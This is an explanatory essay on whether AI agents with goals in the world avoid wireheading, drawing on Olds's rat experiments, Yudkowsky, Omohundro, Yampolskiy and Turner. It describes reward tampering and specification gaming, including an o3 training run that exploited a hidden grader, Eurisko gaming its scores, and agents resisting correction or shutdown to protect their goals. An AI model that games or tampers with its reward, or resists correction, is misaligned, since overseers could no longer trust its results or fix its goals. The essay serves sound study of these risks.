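# Do goals directed at the world protect AI agents from wireheading?

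## What wireheading is, and two explanations for its absence

Wireheading means securing a high reward signal directly, without bringing about what the signal's designers meant it to reward. The word comes from brain research on animals and people with electrodes in the parts of the brain that handle reward. AI researchers borrowed it for machines that gain control of their own scores. Most people hold down jobs, most animals forage, and most of the AI agents that companies sell carry out the tasks people give them. This needs explaining, because work is slow and often fails, and a mind that can give itself reward could get it quickly without working.

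### The rat and the lever

In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, the psychologist James Olds recalls a 1953 experiment in which he put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an enclosure about three feet square and gave it half a second of current each time it walked into one corner. The rat wandered off and came back after the first pulse, did the same more quickly after the second, and stayed after the third. Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then gave rats a lever that switched on the current, and reported the results in Olds and Milner (1954), *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. According to *Olds & Milner, 1954*, a summary by the science-writing group NeuWrite West, the rats had three hours with the current on and half an hour with it off, and the experimenters measured how much of that time they spent pressing. Rats with the electrode in or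 near the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain, pressed frequently for as long as the current was on. At the best sites Olds tested over the years, rats pressed more than twice a second.

Much of what people remember about this experiment comes from later ones. In one, rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever and tolerated four times as much shock as a hungry rat will tolerate to reach food. In another, rats that had 45 minutes a day to eat almost stopped eating when the lever was also available. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, traces the word "wirehead" to the rats of the 1950s and writes that pressing the lever led to premature death. But in Olds's own account, the rats would have starved if the experimenter had not stepped in.

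### Reward signals, policies and utility functions

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring what it does. For example, a ceiling camera might photograph the floor where a cleaning robot works every minute. A program called the grader counts the patches of dirt in each picture and logs a score from 0 to 100, called the reward signal. A learning algorithm then adjusts the robot's control software, called the policy, so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. The policy takes in what the robot senses and picks the next action. The learning algorithm is separate from the policy, so it can stop when the robot leaves the factory while the policy keeps running.

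*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) puts this into symbols. At each step *t* the world is in some state *S*ₜ, the agent acts, and a reward function turns the state into a number, *R*(*S*ₜ; Θ). Θ stands for the function's settings, such as what counts as dirt and how much each patch lowers the reward. A standard agent picks actions that maximise the expected sum of these numbers. But there are two versions of Θ, and most of the problems in this subject arise from differences between them. One holds the settings that would make the number track the task the designers had in mind, and it gives the intended reward. The other holds the settings actually on the computer at step *t*, and it gives the observed reward, which is the only one the agent receives.

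A utility function is a ranking of outcomes that an agent uses to choose between actions. Utility functions and reward signals are easy to confuse because both are often written as numbers to maximise. The grader sends the robot a reward signal after the robot acts. A utility function would be part of the robot, which would use it before acting to compare outcomes, such as a clean kitchen by noon and a clean hall by noon. Training by reward is not guaranteed to give a policy a utility function, let alone one that ranks outcomes by reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that such training usually does not produce a system whose goal is reward.

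### Four things an agent might aim at

One usable test of whether a robot aims at something is whether it would act differently if its beliefs about that thing were different. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use a test of this kind. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. By this sort of test, a cleaning robot could be aiming at any of four things.

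| Aim | In the robot's case | How to get it and leave the floor dirty |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome in the world | There is no dirt on the floor | Impossible |
| The grader's judgement | The program finds no dirt in the picture | Sweep the dirt under the rug |
| The recorded number | The log reads 100 | Write 100 into the log |
| An internal state | The robot's memory represents the floor as clean | Overwrite the memory |

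Normally all four change together, because each causes the next. Dirt on the floor changes the picture, the picture changes the verdict, the verdict changes the log, and the robot updates its memory to match. Watching the robot clean therefore reveals very little about which of the four it is pursuing. Similarly, Højmark and colleagues point out that when the grader rewards the behaviour the developers intended, a language model that pursues the grader's judgement behaves identically to one that pursues what the developers intended.

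The grader's judgement is a fact about the world outside the robot, just as the clean floor is, so the four aims can't be sorted into an outward one for the clean floor and inward ones for everything to do with scoring. A robot that wants a good verdict has to find out what the camera can see and what the program counts, and it can't settle either by adjusting its own memory. Even the log may be on a server in another building. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that any statement of a task exists physically somewhere, as a reward function stored on a computer or as preferences in a person's head.

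A world-directed goal therefore has to be one whose fulfilment depends on how things are outside both the agent and its scoring process. Wanting a clean floor meets this definition, but wanting the grader's approval doesn't, because the grader is outside the agent but part of the scoring process. The definition is harder to apply when the task itself is to please someone. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a system that routes traffic and find no clear line between giving drivers useful directions and nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach, both of which leave the drivers satisfied.

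### Gaming, tampering and wireheading

Specification gaming means earning a high score by an unintended solution. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, a boat in a racing game got points for hitting green blocks along the track, so it went round in circles hitting the same blocks and never finished the race. In both cases, the scoring worked as its designers had written it, but they had chosen the wrong thing to reward.

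Reward tampering means changing the mechanism that computes or records the reward. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) compares it to an employee hacking the payroll system to add a zero to their salary. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information it receives. The cleaning robot would tamper with the function by rewriting the program that counts dirt, and with the information by taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. In their notation, a gaming agent finds a state that scores well under the existing Θ, while an agent that tampers with the function changes Θ.

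Wireheading overlaps with tampering, and some writers use the words interchangeably. An agent tampers when it alters a mechanism, and it wireheads when it gets the reward in place of doing the work. A robot that rewrites its grader but still cleans the floor has tampered without wireheading. The rats, the original example of wireheading, did not tamper, because Olds had installed the electrode and the lever for them.

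Researchers don't draw these lines consistently. Anthropic treats tampering as a kind of specification gaming, whereas Everitt and colleagues define tampering to exclude gaming. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, class wireheading as the part of reward hacking (a common name for exploiting flaws in a reward function) in which the agent manipulates the measurement. Some cases are borderline under any of these schemes. For example, a simulated gripper learned to hover between the camera and an object so that the human evaluator thought the gripper had grasped it. Krakovna and colleagues list this as gaming, but it is similar to putting tape over the lens.

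### A reward signal is not a pleasure

The training algorithm uses the number in the cleaning robot's log only to determine which actions to make more likely. Olds, in contrast, thought of his rats' reward as something that feels good, and described his first rat as having "an excited and happy look". Suppose the robot's makers subtract 100 from every score, so that a perfect floor earns 0 and everything else earns less. Over a fixed number of steps, the same policy is still best. If positive scores were pleasures and negative scores pains, the subtraction would make a pleasant life miserable without changing what the best robot does.

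A hedonic state is how good or bad an experience feels, if there is an experience at all. Yampolskiy knew of no method for making a computer feel pleasure or pain, and saw no reason to think that a system would find negative points painful. Even in rats, reward and pleasure are not tightly linked. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, distinguishes "wanting" a reward from "liking" it, and measures liking by the faces rats make at a sweet taste. When he and his colleagues removed nearly all of the rats' dopamine, the rats stopped wanting to eat, but their reactions to sweetness stayed normal. When they used an electrode to stimulate the brain systems that release dopamine, the rats wanted to eat intensely but liked the taste no more than before. These tests used food, so they don't settle what a rat at Olds's lever felt, but it may have wanted the stimulation more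 than it liked it. The explanations for the absence of wireheading don't depend on whether any AI system feels anything.

### Why would an agent go on working?

If the cleaning robot can write 100 into its own log at any time, and its objective is the number in the log, it has no reason to sweep. Africa and Ting prove a general version of this. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, manipulation is available at every step and always yields 1, and honest work yields at most *r*, which is less than 1. Then manipulating now beats working now by at least 1 − *r*, however heavily the agent discounts the future. After one step of honest work, the agent can at best get 1 at every later step. It could have got the same later rewards after manipulating, so by working it only gives up part of the first reward. The result holds for an agent that maximises the observed reward, but it doesn't establish which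 real agents do this.

Some agents keep working on their tasks only because they can't tamper with how their success is measured. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues judged that most reinforcement learning agents lacked the capability for serious tampering. An early exception was Eurisko, a program from the late 1970s that could revise its own rules in search of interesting discoveries. Yampolskiy quotes its creator, Doug Lenat, who some mornings found that Eurisko had rated making no errors as highly as making discoveries and had then done nothing for the rest of the night. Lenat fixed this by moving the code that judged success to where Eurisko could not modify it. Lack of access is a weaker explanation now than it was then. Højmark and colleagues describe a training version of OpenAI's o3 model that added an irrelevant pattern to its code because a hidden grading script in its workspace checked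 for it.

There are two main explanations for why we see so little wireheading among agents that do have access. It may be rare only because selection removes it, or it may be rare even among newly created agents. The essayist Brian Tomasik (2014) asked which is true and said that he had no confident answer.

The competition explanation is that wireheaders arise often but don't last. If a manufacturer ships a thousand robots and four hundred of them discover the log and stop cleaning, customers will send those four hundred back. A year later, every robot still in use works hard, and a visitor might conclude that robots do so by nature. Similarly, animals that stimulate themselves instead of feeding and mating leave fewer descendants. Yampolskiy reports a similar argument about machines, that nobody has a reason to pay for a system that gives itself counterfeit reward and ignores its orders.

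If the outward-goals explanation is right, few of the thousand robots would tamper with the log. A robot whose goal is a clean floor gains nothing from a false entry, and ends up with a dirtier floor if the entry leads it to stop sweeping. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk, made similar arguments, and Tomasik worked the argument through for both animals and machines. Turner's claim about training gives a different reason to expect the same result, which is that a system that never learned to pursue reward has no motive to seize it.

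Both explanations fit a world full of productive agents, and both could be partly true. They differ about what an examination of the thousand robots would find on the first day, before any customer had complained, and about what happens when the sorting stops. If only competition keeps wireheading rare, it should become common among systems that have no rivals and that nobody can send back, but the end of competition should make little difference if the agents' goals keep it rare.

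A third possibility is that an agent wants reward and works hard anyway. Olds's rats would press one lever as many as 100 times to gain access to a second lever that delivered the current. A cleaning robot could want a high number in the log and still sweep all day, because someone audits the log or because sweeping is the easiest way it knows to reach 100. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a terminal reward-seeker, which treats the grader's approval as an end in itself, from an instrumental one, which pursues approval to protect some other objective, such as avoiding modification. They expect that a competent reward-seeker of either sort may score just as well as a model that does what its developers intend, in which case training would not penalise it. Customers would have no reason to return such a robot, and a count of robots that had stopped cleaning would miss it.

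## The argument that an agent with goals in the world would refuse to wirehead

The outward-goals explanation depends on the argument that a robot that wants a clean floor gains nothing from a false log entry. The argument is good, but it applies only to agents with goals directed at the world, and it doesn't show that any particular machine has such a goal.

### Yudkowsky's answer to the pleasure argument

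*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design for AI that would benefit people, answers the common objection that any superintelligence would maximise its own pleasure because nothing else is rational. Yudkowsky replies that a mind can do without pleasure and pain. In his example, an AI walking across a room gets distracted and trips over a banana peel. It can learn from this without feeling pain. It can work out that the distraction delayed its arrival, and then deliberately give more weight to the mental habits that were prompting it to look at the floor. This corrects its behaviour as pain would, but the AI does it because it wants to get across the room.

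A subtler version of the objection holds that even if an AI feels nothing, some piece of its code has to register that it has achieved a goal, and the output of that code will become the real goal. A cleaning robot, for example, would stop wanting a clean floor and start wanting a log that reads 100. Yudkowsky calls this the wirehead fallacy. He points out that an ordinary thought, such as the robot's conclusion that the floor is now clean, can register success in place of a fixed device like a counter. On its own, this does little to answer the objection, because the robot could come to want the thought instead of the clean floor.

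Yudkowsky's next, better reply supposes that every indicator of success does replace the success it indicates. A mind with a pleasure counter would then come to want a high count, and Yudkowsky imagines it consuming solar systems to store larger and larger numbers. But the mind knows about the counter only through its beliefs, so those beliefs are an indicator of the indicator. By the same logic, it should lose interest in the counter and want only to believe that the count is high, then want to believe that it believes this, and so on without end. The objectors stop at the counter, but their principle gives no reason to. And if a mind can care about a counter, which is a physical thing outside its beliefs, it's hard to see why it couldn't care about a floor.

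This refutes the claim that an indicator must become the goal, but it doesn't rule out that one sometimes does. A machine can coherently aim for a high count without caring what it believes about the count.

Later writers built on a reply about timing. Pleasure arrives after the decision that leads to it, so only the anticipation of pleasure can influence that decision. According to Yudkowsky, an AI that imagined its goal system breaking down and flooding it with pleasure would judge that future by the goals it has now. A future in which the robot sits in bliss on a filthy floor does badly by those goals, so the AI would react with "Uh oh" and not "Oh boy!", even though the future robot would be delighted.

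Yudkowsky argues that an agent can protect its goals for the sake of those goals without circular reasoning, because the content of a goal is separate from its representation. A man who says he cares about hamburgers because otherwise he would end up with fewer hamburgers is arguing in a circle. But Yudkowsky can refuse a lobotomy on the grounds that he values his intelligence without arguing in a circle, even though his frontal lobes take part in the decision. Similarly, a clean floor is distinct from the bytes in which the robot stores its goal of a clean floor. The robot can protect the bytes in order to get floors cleaned, and it would judge a rewrite that left the floor dirty to be a bad plan. Yudkowsky thinks such a plan wouldn't even tempt it, because the agent rates actions only by how well it expects them to fulfil its final goals.

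### Omohundro's chess machine

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteract them. One is to guard against counterfeit utility, meaning anything that produces the signs of success without actual success. Human societies have the same problem when people forge banknotes or students hack the school computer to change their grades.

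Omohundro's main example is a chess machine whose utility function is the total number of games it will win in the future. The machine keeps a count of its wins in memory and could raise the count without playing. But its model of the world includes a model of itself, which it uses before acting to predict what would happen if it spent its time incrementing the counter. It predicts that it would win fewer games, because it would have stopped playing. Since its utility depends on games won, it rejects the plan, and Omohundro expects it to work hard to prevent anything similar from happening to it.

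Omohundro uses a different chess machine to explain why people still take drugs. People evolved this machine instead of designing it, and it had no access to its internals while it evolved. Its utility function might have become "maximise this counter", because the counter rose with the number of wins throughout its evolution. If someone then gave the machine access to its internals, it would correctly conclude that it could do much better by incrementing the counter than by playing chess. So a machine is protected from wireheading only if it understands itself and represents its true goal. If it represents only a proxy, it will increase the proxy without achieving the goal.

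In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) says that whether an AI is vulnerable to wireheading depends "very critically" on how its designers formulate the utility function. He says an AI told to make a register as big as possible will increment the register, but designers don't have that problem if they formulate the function in terms of what they want to happen in the world.

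In the same talk, Omohundro gives a reason to expect advanced AI systems to have utility functions. An agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, and other people can make money out of him. Competition therefore pushes agents towards consistency, and Omohundro thinks a self-improving AI would remove its own inconsistencies before anyone exploited them. But an agent that wants only a big number in a register has perfectly consistent preferences, so this pressure does not favour agents that want to win over agents that want the number. Omohundro's reason to expect rational agents therefore does not show that they would refuse to wirehead.

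Yampolskiy quotes a thought experiment from Yudkowsky (2011), *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows that the pill would make him more likely to kill them. Yudkowsky takes this to suggest that rational agents will ordinarily modify themselves only in ways that preserve what they want. Yampolskiy also cites him for the contrasting case of a reward-maximising system that seizes control of its reward channel, perhaps killing everyone who might interfere with it. This system hasn't malfunctioned, because its programmers built it to maximise expected reward.

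Like Gandhi, a reward maximiser would refuse a pill that changed what it wanted, because if it stopped wanting reward it would collect less of it. But Gandhi's goal, unlike the maximiser's, also gives him a reason to refuse anything that only makes the goal seem achieved. An agent can therefore be stable enough to protect its goals and still wirehead. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* allows for this. It sets aside agents whose only goal is to maximise expected reward, because they may hijack their own reward function, and restricts its claims to AI whose utility function "encodes value for states of affairs".

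### A thousand paperclips or none

A small example can help check which agents refuse which forms of wireheading. Suppose an agent's current goal is to make paperclips, and it keeps a counter in memory of how many it has made. It can choose option A, which is to make 1,000 paperclips. Under option B, it makes none and sets the counter to 1,000,000. Under option C, it makes none and rewrites its goal so that its future self will give an empty warehouse a score of 1,000,000.

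| Option | Score by present goal (paperclips made) | Score by counter | Score by the future self's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: make 1,000 paperclips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B: make none, set the counter to 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0, or 1,000,000 if the future self trusts the counter |
| C: make none, rewrite the goal | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

An agent that chooses by its present goal picks A, and one that chooses by the counter picks B. An agent that chooses by its future self's judgment picks C, or is indifferent between B and C if it expects its future self to trust the counter.

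The last two agents would sometimes pick A too. If somebody locks the counter, the agent that goes by the counter has to make paperclips to raise it. If nobody can rewrite the goal and the future self will check the warehouse, the agent that goes by the future verdict also has to make paperclips. But only the agent that goes by its present goal picks A whether or not anyone can change the counter or the goal. Raising the fake numbers from a million to a trillion makes no difference to it, because it doesn't use them to decide.

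Tomasik distinguishes agents that wirehead from those that resist by whether they evaluate utility after or before acting. An agent that evaluates utility afterwards can choose an action that includes rewriting its utility function to give that action the highest possible score. This doesn't work if the agent evaluates the action beforehand, using its unaltered function. Tomasik said that he was putting this crudely and hadn't thought about the problem a lot.

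The test explains why one agent picks A and another picks C, but it doesn't rule out B. An agent whose goal is a high counter will still set the counter to a million, even if it evaluates every option beforehand by that unaltered goal. The fault is in its goal, not in when it evaluates the options. The wireheading agent in Tomasik's own illustration is of this kind. It reasons that its goal is to maximise the reported reward value, and that rewriting its source code is the fastest and surest way to do so.

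So the argument works only if the agent's goal refers to the world, the agent judges its options by the goal it has now, and it correctly predicts that tampering will produce no paperclips. The table states that B makes none, but a real agent would have to work this out. Critics have attacked all three premises.

### Can a goal in code refer to the world?

A utility function in a computer program can't access the world directly, so it takes its input from the agent's model of the world. The agent can therefore seem to be maximising the state of its model, which it could do more easily by feeding the model false information. Yampolskiy discusses an imaginary device called the delusion box, which lets an agent control its own observations. He cites a theoretical result that a reinforcement learning agent would use one, because its reward is part of what it observes.

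The reply is that the agent chooses between plans by predicting their outcomes with its current model. Suppose the cleaning robot considers taping a photograph over the camera lens. It predicts that the camera will show a clean floor and that the floor itself will be dirty. If its utility function is calculated from the predicted state of the floor, the plan gets a low score, even though the function never has access to the real floor. A woman who buys life insurance for her children also acts on a prediction about a future she will never see. She wants her children to have money, so she wouldn't accept a cheaper policy that only made her believe they would.

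Yampolskiy quotes two researchers who developed this reply in more detail. Daniel Dewey considered an agent whose utility function takes in its whole history of observations and actions. He argued that a properly designed function would account for how reliable the agent's sensors are. If the agent tampers with its camera, the history will contain evidence of the tampering, and the function will no longer count the camera's observations as reliable. Bill Hibbard proposed defining the goals in terms of the agent's model of external reality. When people deliberately alter their perceptions, they understand that the world outside hasn't changed, so they have no reason to change their evaluation of it. Hibbard admitted that a utility function defined this way has no simple mathematical expression.

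That price seems to me the heart of the matter.

The argument works only if the agent's model represents the floor separately from the picture of it, and the utility function is attached to the floor. Engineers can refer to a register in one line of code, but nobody knows how to specify "the floor is clean" that way. Yampolskiy lists binding the utility function to the real world as a possible solution to wireheading, but comments that it isn't obvious how to do it.

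Even a goal that starts out directed at the right thing may lose its clear meaning if the agent learns more about the world and replaces the concepts in which the goal was framed. Yampolskiy lists these "ontological crises" among the dangers, and adds that a clever agent might revise its concepts on purpose to disable part of its reward mechanism. Deliberate revision is less worrying, because the agent would have to find it attractive by the goal it already held, and a robot that wants clean floors has no reason to redefine "clean". But neither Yudkowsky's nor Omohundro's argument guarantees that the goal will keep its meaning when the agent revises its concepts because it has learned more.

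The objection therefore shows that it is hard for an agent to have a goal directed at the world, and that intelligence alone isn't enough. It doesn't show that such goals are impossible.

### Why the present goal should decide

An agent needs some standard when it chooses, and the obvious candidate is whatever it currently wants. Yampolskiy suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design might stop using this standard. It might realise that, whatever its goals are, its overall "meta-goal" is to fulfil goals in general. It could then swap its difficult goals for easy ones.

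This objection infers what an agent wants from what it does, but the behavior isn't enough to show that. A chess player may notice that she always tries to win whatever game she is playing, but it doesn't follow that she would like to give up chess for a game she could win more easily. The paperclip agent would be tempted by option C only if it wanted its goals fulfilled, whatever they were. Such an agent is possible, but it could satisfy that want by changing itself, so its goal isn't directed at the world and it isn't a counterexample to the argument.

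There are exceptions, and Omohundro lists some. A utility function might refer to itself. For example, an agent that wants to maximise the total time for which its stored utility function has the value zero would do best to change that function. Omohundro considers this case obscure and probably not something anyone would want to build. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge even when that leaves it worse off, and show this desire to its enemies so that they leave it alone. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) adds agents under pressure, such as a very poor system that takes a marketer's money in return for adopting a desire to promote his products.

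In all of these cases, the agent changes its goal because the change serves its present goal. Suppose a rival offers to make 2,000 paperclips if the paperclip agent accepts the rewrite in option C. By the agent's present goal, the offer is worth 2,000 and option A is worth 1,000, so the agent should accept if it trusts the rival, even though it would then be content to do nothing. An outward goal makes an agent refuse to wirehead when wireheading is bad for that goal, which is nearly always, but not always, the case.

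An agent that judges changes by its present goal will protect that goal whether it is good or bad. Omohundro's chess robot resists anyone who tries to make it play checkers as well as chess, because it would then play less chess. It also tries to stop people from unplugging it. If its designers gave it the wrong goal, the disposition that keeps it from wireheading will also keep it from accepting a correction.

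Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could accept some changes to its goals. In his design, the AI can recognise that a future version of itself might have better goals, and it doesn't oppose a change that comes about in a valid way. It would still oppose wireheading, which he classes as an "extraneous" cause of change. This allows the AI to be corrected but somewhat weakens the original argument, because the agent no longer judges a change only by how many paperclips will result. It also has to tell good reasons for changing its goals from bad ones, and it could get this wrong.

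### Wireheading by mistake

Tomasik grants that an agent with goals in the world might still wirehead by accident. It might make a bad update to its beliefs, or fail to notice that a change to its own code would corrupt its goals.

In the paperclip example, a little confusion is enough to make the agent choose the fake. Let *q* be the probability the agent assigns to setting the counter to 1,000,000 creating a million paperclips. It then expects 1,000,000 × *q* paperclips from option B, which is more than the 1,000 from option A whenever *q* is above 0.001. An agent that is 99% sure that B is a fake still expects 10,000 paperclips from it and picks it, even though it wants paperclips rather than a high count and judges by its present goal. It goes wrong because a fake reward can easily be made enormous, so a slight chance that the fake is real can outweigh a modest real achievement.

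A sensible agent would have some defences. It should find B less believable as the number gets bigger, since a keystroke that creates a trillion paperclips is stranger than one that creates ten. It could also make a small change to the counter and then look in the warehouse. These defences should work well for an agent that clearly distinguishes the counter from the paperclips, but they won't help one that checks its warehouse by reading the counter.

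Yampolskiy raises a similar worry about self-modification. An agent that predicted the consequences of changing its reward function with 99% accuracy, far better than any animal can, would still get one decision in a hundred wrong. A superintelligent machine will make trillions of decisions per second, so he concludes that it would go astray as soon as someone turned it on. He makes the same point about the Gandhi example, which assumes that Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does, while in real life someone who finds a pill has to guess.

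He's right that 99% isn't good enough for a machine that constantly rewrites itself. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of ruining the agent's goals, they have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving 100 rewrites. But hardly any of those trillions of decisions would be about whether to rewrite the agent's goals, and some of the errors would be refusals of harmless changes. An agent that knows how fallible it is can also leave its goals alone, just as Gandhi can refuse a pill without knowing what is in it.

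Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should treat any action that explicitly refers to its goal system as possibly problematic, and take no such action while it is not intelligent enough to predict the results. It could relax this ban as its predictions improve. He thought the rule would last longer than sealing off the goal system, as Lenat did with Eurisko. The rule is sensible, but it covers only deliberate changes to the goal system. An agent also changes its model of the world whenever it learns something, and it can't reasonably refuse to learn.

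Mistakes of this kind are also hard to reverse. An agent that wrongly rejects a good change can reconsider later, but one that has mistakenly rewritten its goal so that everything looks perfect has no reason to change it back. Even rare errors can therefore add up. For a 99% chance of making a million independent changes without such a mistake, the chance of one at each change can be at most about one in a hundred million. Nobody has shown that an agent couldn't be this reliable, but the argument from world-directed goals doesn't show that it would be.

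Yampolskiy concluded in 2014 that wireheading in rational, self-improving machines above a certain capacity "remains an unsolved problem". He knew that many researchers disagreed and believed such machines would choose not to wirehead. His paper surveys the topic and makes arguments but reports no experiments, and the arithmetic about trillions of decisions is weaker than he makes it sound. Still, he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Omohundro less than his conclusion suggests. He writes that a person with a goal they wouldn't give up for anything is "essentially wirehead proof", which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Omohundro claim. But he doubts that anyone knows how to give a machine such a goal and make sure the machine keeps it.

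He has a point here. Developers who train an AI agent by reward don't write a utility function into it. Their reward signal is like the counter in Omohundro's evolved chess machine, because it usually, but not always, goes up when the agent does what they want.

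## What training by reward puts into a policy

Each step of training by reward only makes some of a cleaning robot's behaviour more likely and some less, so the robot may not come to want clean floors, even if its developers hope it will. A policy can become very good at earning reward without wanting reward, or even representing it. So a trained system wouldn't necessarily wirehead as soon as it got access to its log. But training doesn't necessarily give the system a goal directed at the world either, and the refusal argument depends on the system having one.

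### A single step of training

One of the simplest algorithms for training a policy by reward is REINFORCE. The policy acts, a reward comes back, and the algorithm changes the policy by

Δθ = α(r − b)∇log π(a|s)

Here θ is the list of weights, the numbers that determine how the policy responds to what it senses. (Everitt and colleagues used capital Θ for the settings of the reward function, which are separate.) A large neural network has billions of weights, and Δθ is the change to them after one action. The policy took action *a* in situation *s*, and π(a|s) is the probability of its doing so. The gradient, ∇log π(a|s), is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The reward is *r*, and the baseline *b* is usually the average reward the policy has been earning. The learning rate α is a small positive number that scales the change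 to the weights.

Suppose the cleaning robot has been averaging 60 points, and it happens to sweep under a table and scores 80. Then *r* − *b* is 20, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the robot more likely to sweep under tables in similar situations. If it had scored 50, *r* − *b* would have been −10, and the algorithm would have made the same action less likely, with a step half as large. If it had scored 60, the weights would not have changed.

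The reward enters this equation only as a multiplier. The policy and its action determine the direction of the change, and the reward determines its size and whether it is reversed. The robot never receives the score of 80 unless the engineers include it in what the robot senses. The update changes the robot's weights, so it behaves a little differently the next time it sees a table. PPO, a more widely used relative of REINFORCE, limits how far each update can move the policy but uses reward in much the same way.

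A policy can still represent reward or want it. If thoughts about reward help produce actions that score well, the algorithm can strengthen those thoughts along with everything else that contributed. Whether this happens depends on the particular policy and its history, and the equation doesn't guarantee it.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, built a larger argument on this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He quotes a standard textbook that describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". He thinks most people in the field read this as a description of what trained agents try to do, and says he believed it himself through a doctorate on the theory. He suggested calling reward a "cognition-updater" instead, because "reward" suggests something anybody would want.

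Turner later separated three claims in the essay. The weakest is that reward is not automatically a trained system's goal just because of how reward is defined. This follows from the equation, and it would still be true if every trained system turned out to want reward, because that would be an empirical finding.

He also claims that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals. If a designer gives a robot points for putting trash in a can, Turner thinks it is usually better to read the points as a schedule for strengthening certain behaviour, such as recognising trash and walking towards it, than as a statement of how good it is to have the trash put away. He says this reading fits reward shaping, a common practice in which engineers give points for intermediate steps that they don't value in themselves.

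Turner has softened this claim. The forum copy of his essay concludes that reward is "not an optimization target at all", while the version on his own site concludes only that reward doesn't automatically describe the values of the trained AI. The softer version is easier to defend. A designer can write a reward function to express what she wants, but the trained AI won't necessarily want the same thing.

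The most important claim for wireheading is that systems trained by reinforcement will not primarily value their reward signal. This is a prediction, and neither the definition nor the equation proves it. Turner supports it mainly with an example. Someone goes out with friends and eats a slice of pizza, and the taste releases reward in the brain. A process called credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led there, such as "The pizza shop is nearby" and the routine for taking out a wallet. Hardly any of these thoughts are about reward. If the person ate the slice while thinking about how rewarding it would be, credit assignment would strengthen that thought too, and Turner accepts that enough of this would lead to wireheading. But it would also strengthen the thought about where the shop was, which even this person needed to get there.

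The same goes for a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Suppose the robot later learns that the button changes its weights, and works out that pressing the button itself would make it more likely to do so again. Its training has strengthened thoughts about trash, so this prospect gives it no reason to press. Turner's colleague Quintin Pope adds that the robot might still want control of the button to stop people from changing its values, which would be dangerous but wouldn't be wireheading.

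Turner expects an agent to start pursuing "some aspect of a historical correlate of reward" before it could start pursuing reward. An agent that already wants trash put away will then refuse to wirehead, as in Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's arguments, where Omohundro's example is a chess machine that refuses to fake its wins. Turner thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead. They learn to care about dogs, for example, and don't want to become someone who doesn't.

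However, many things have historically correlated with reward. In one of Turner's examples, an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object. Training then favours reaching red objects as much as reaching the goal. For the cleaning robot, the correlates include a camera image of a clean floor as well as the clean floor itself. A robot that learned to want the image would tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, and it would protect its goal as firmly as a robot that wanted the floor to be clean.

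Turner gives a good reason to doubt that reward is the default goal, but he doesn't show that the default goal is directed at the world. An agent could learn to seek a favourable judgement from the grader without caring about the number the grader writes down.

### Behaviour that a policy never tries

Some theorems seem to contradict Turner, because they guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table estimating how good each state of the world is, and repeatedly updates each estimate using the estimates for the states that can come next. If taking a certain drug on the other side of the world is hugely rewarding, the high value will spread back step by step to the agent's current state, and the agent will set off to take the drug.

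Turner replies that people can decide not to try drugs, and that the theorems rely on conditions no real agent meets, because an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. A real agent leaves most actions untried, and wireheading may be one of them. An algorithm like REINFORCE can't strengthen an action that the policy never takes.

A policy with a single weight, θ, illustrates how much this matters. In each episode, the policy either works, for a reward of 1, or tampers with its log, for a reward of 10. It tampers with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so the odds of tampering against working are e^θ. Here *b* is fixed at 1 and α at 0.1. When the policy works, *r* − *b* is zero and θ doesn't change. When it first tampers, the gradient is very close to 1, so θ rises by about 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9. This multiplies the odds by e^0.9, or about 2.5.

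| Starting probability of tampering | Average wait for the first act of tampering | Chance of at least one in 100,000 episodes | Average time until tampering is about as likely as work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,000,000 episodes | About 10% | About 1,700,000 episodes |
| One in a thousand | 1,000 episodes | Nearly 100% | About 1,700 episodes |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Most of the training time passes before the first accident, because each accident makes the next come sooner. If the chance of tampering starts at one in a million, about sixteen accidents make tampering as likely as work. But a developer who stops after 100,000 episodes will probably have a policy that has never tampered and is no more likely to tamper than when training started.

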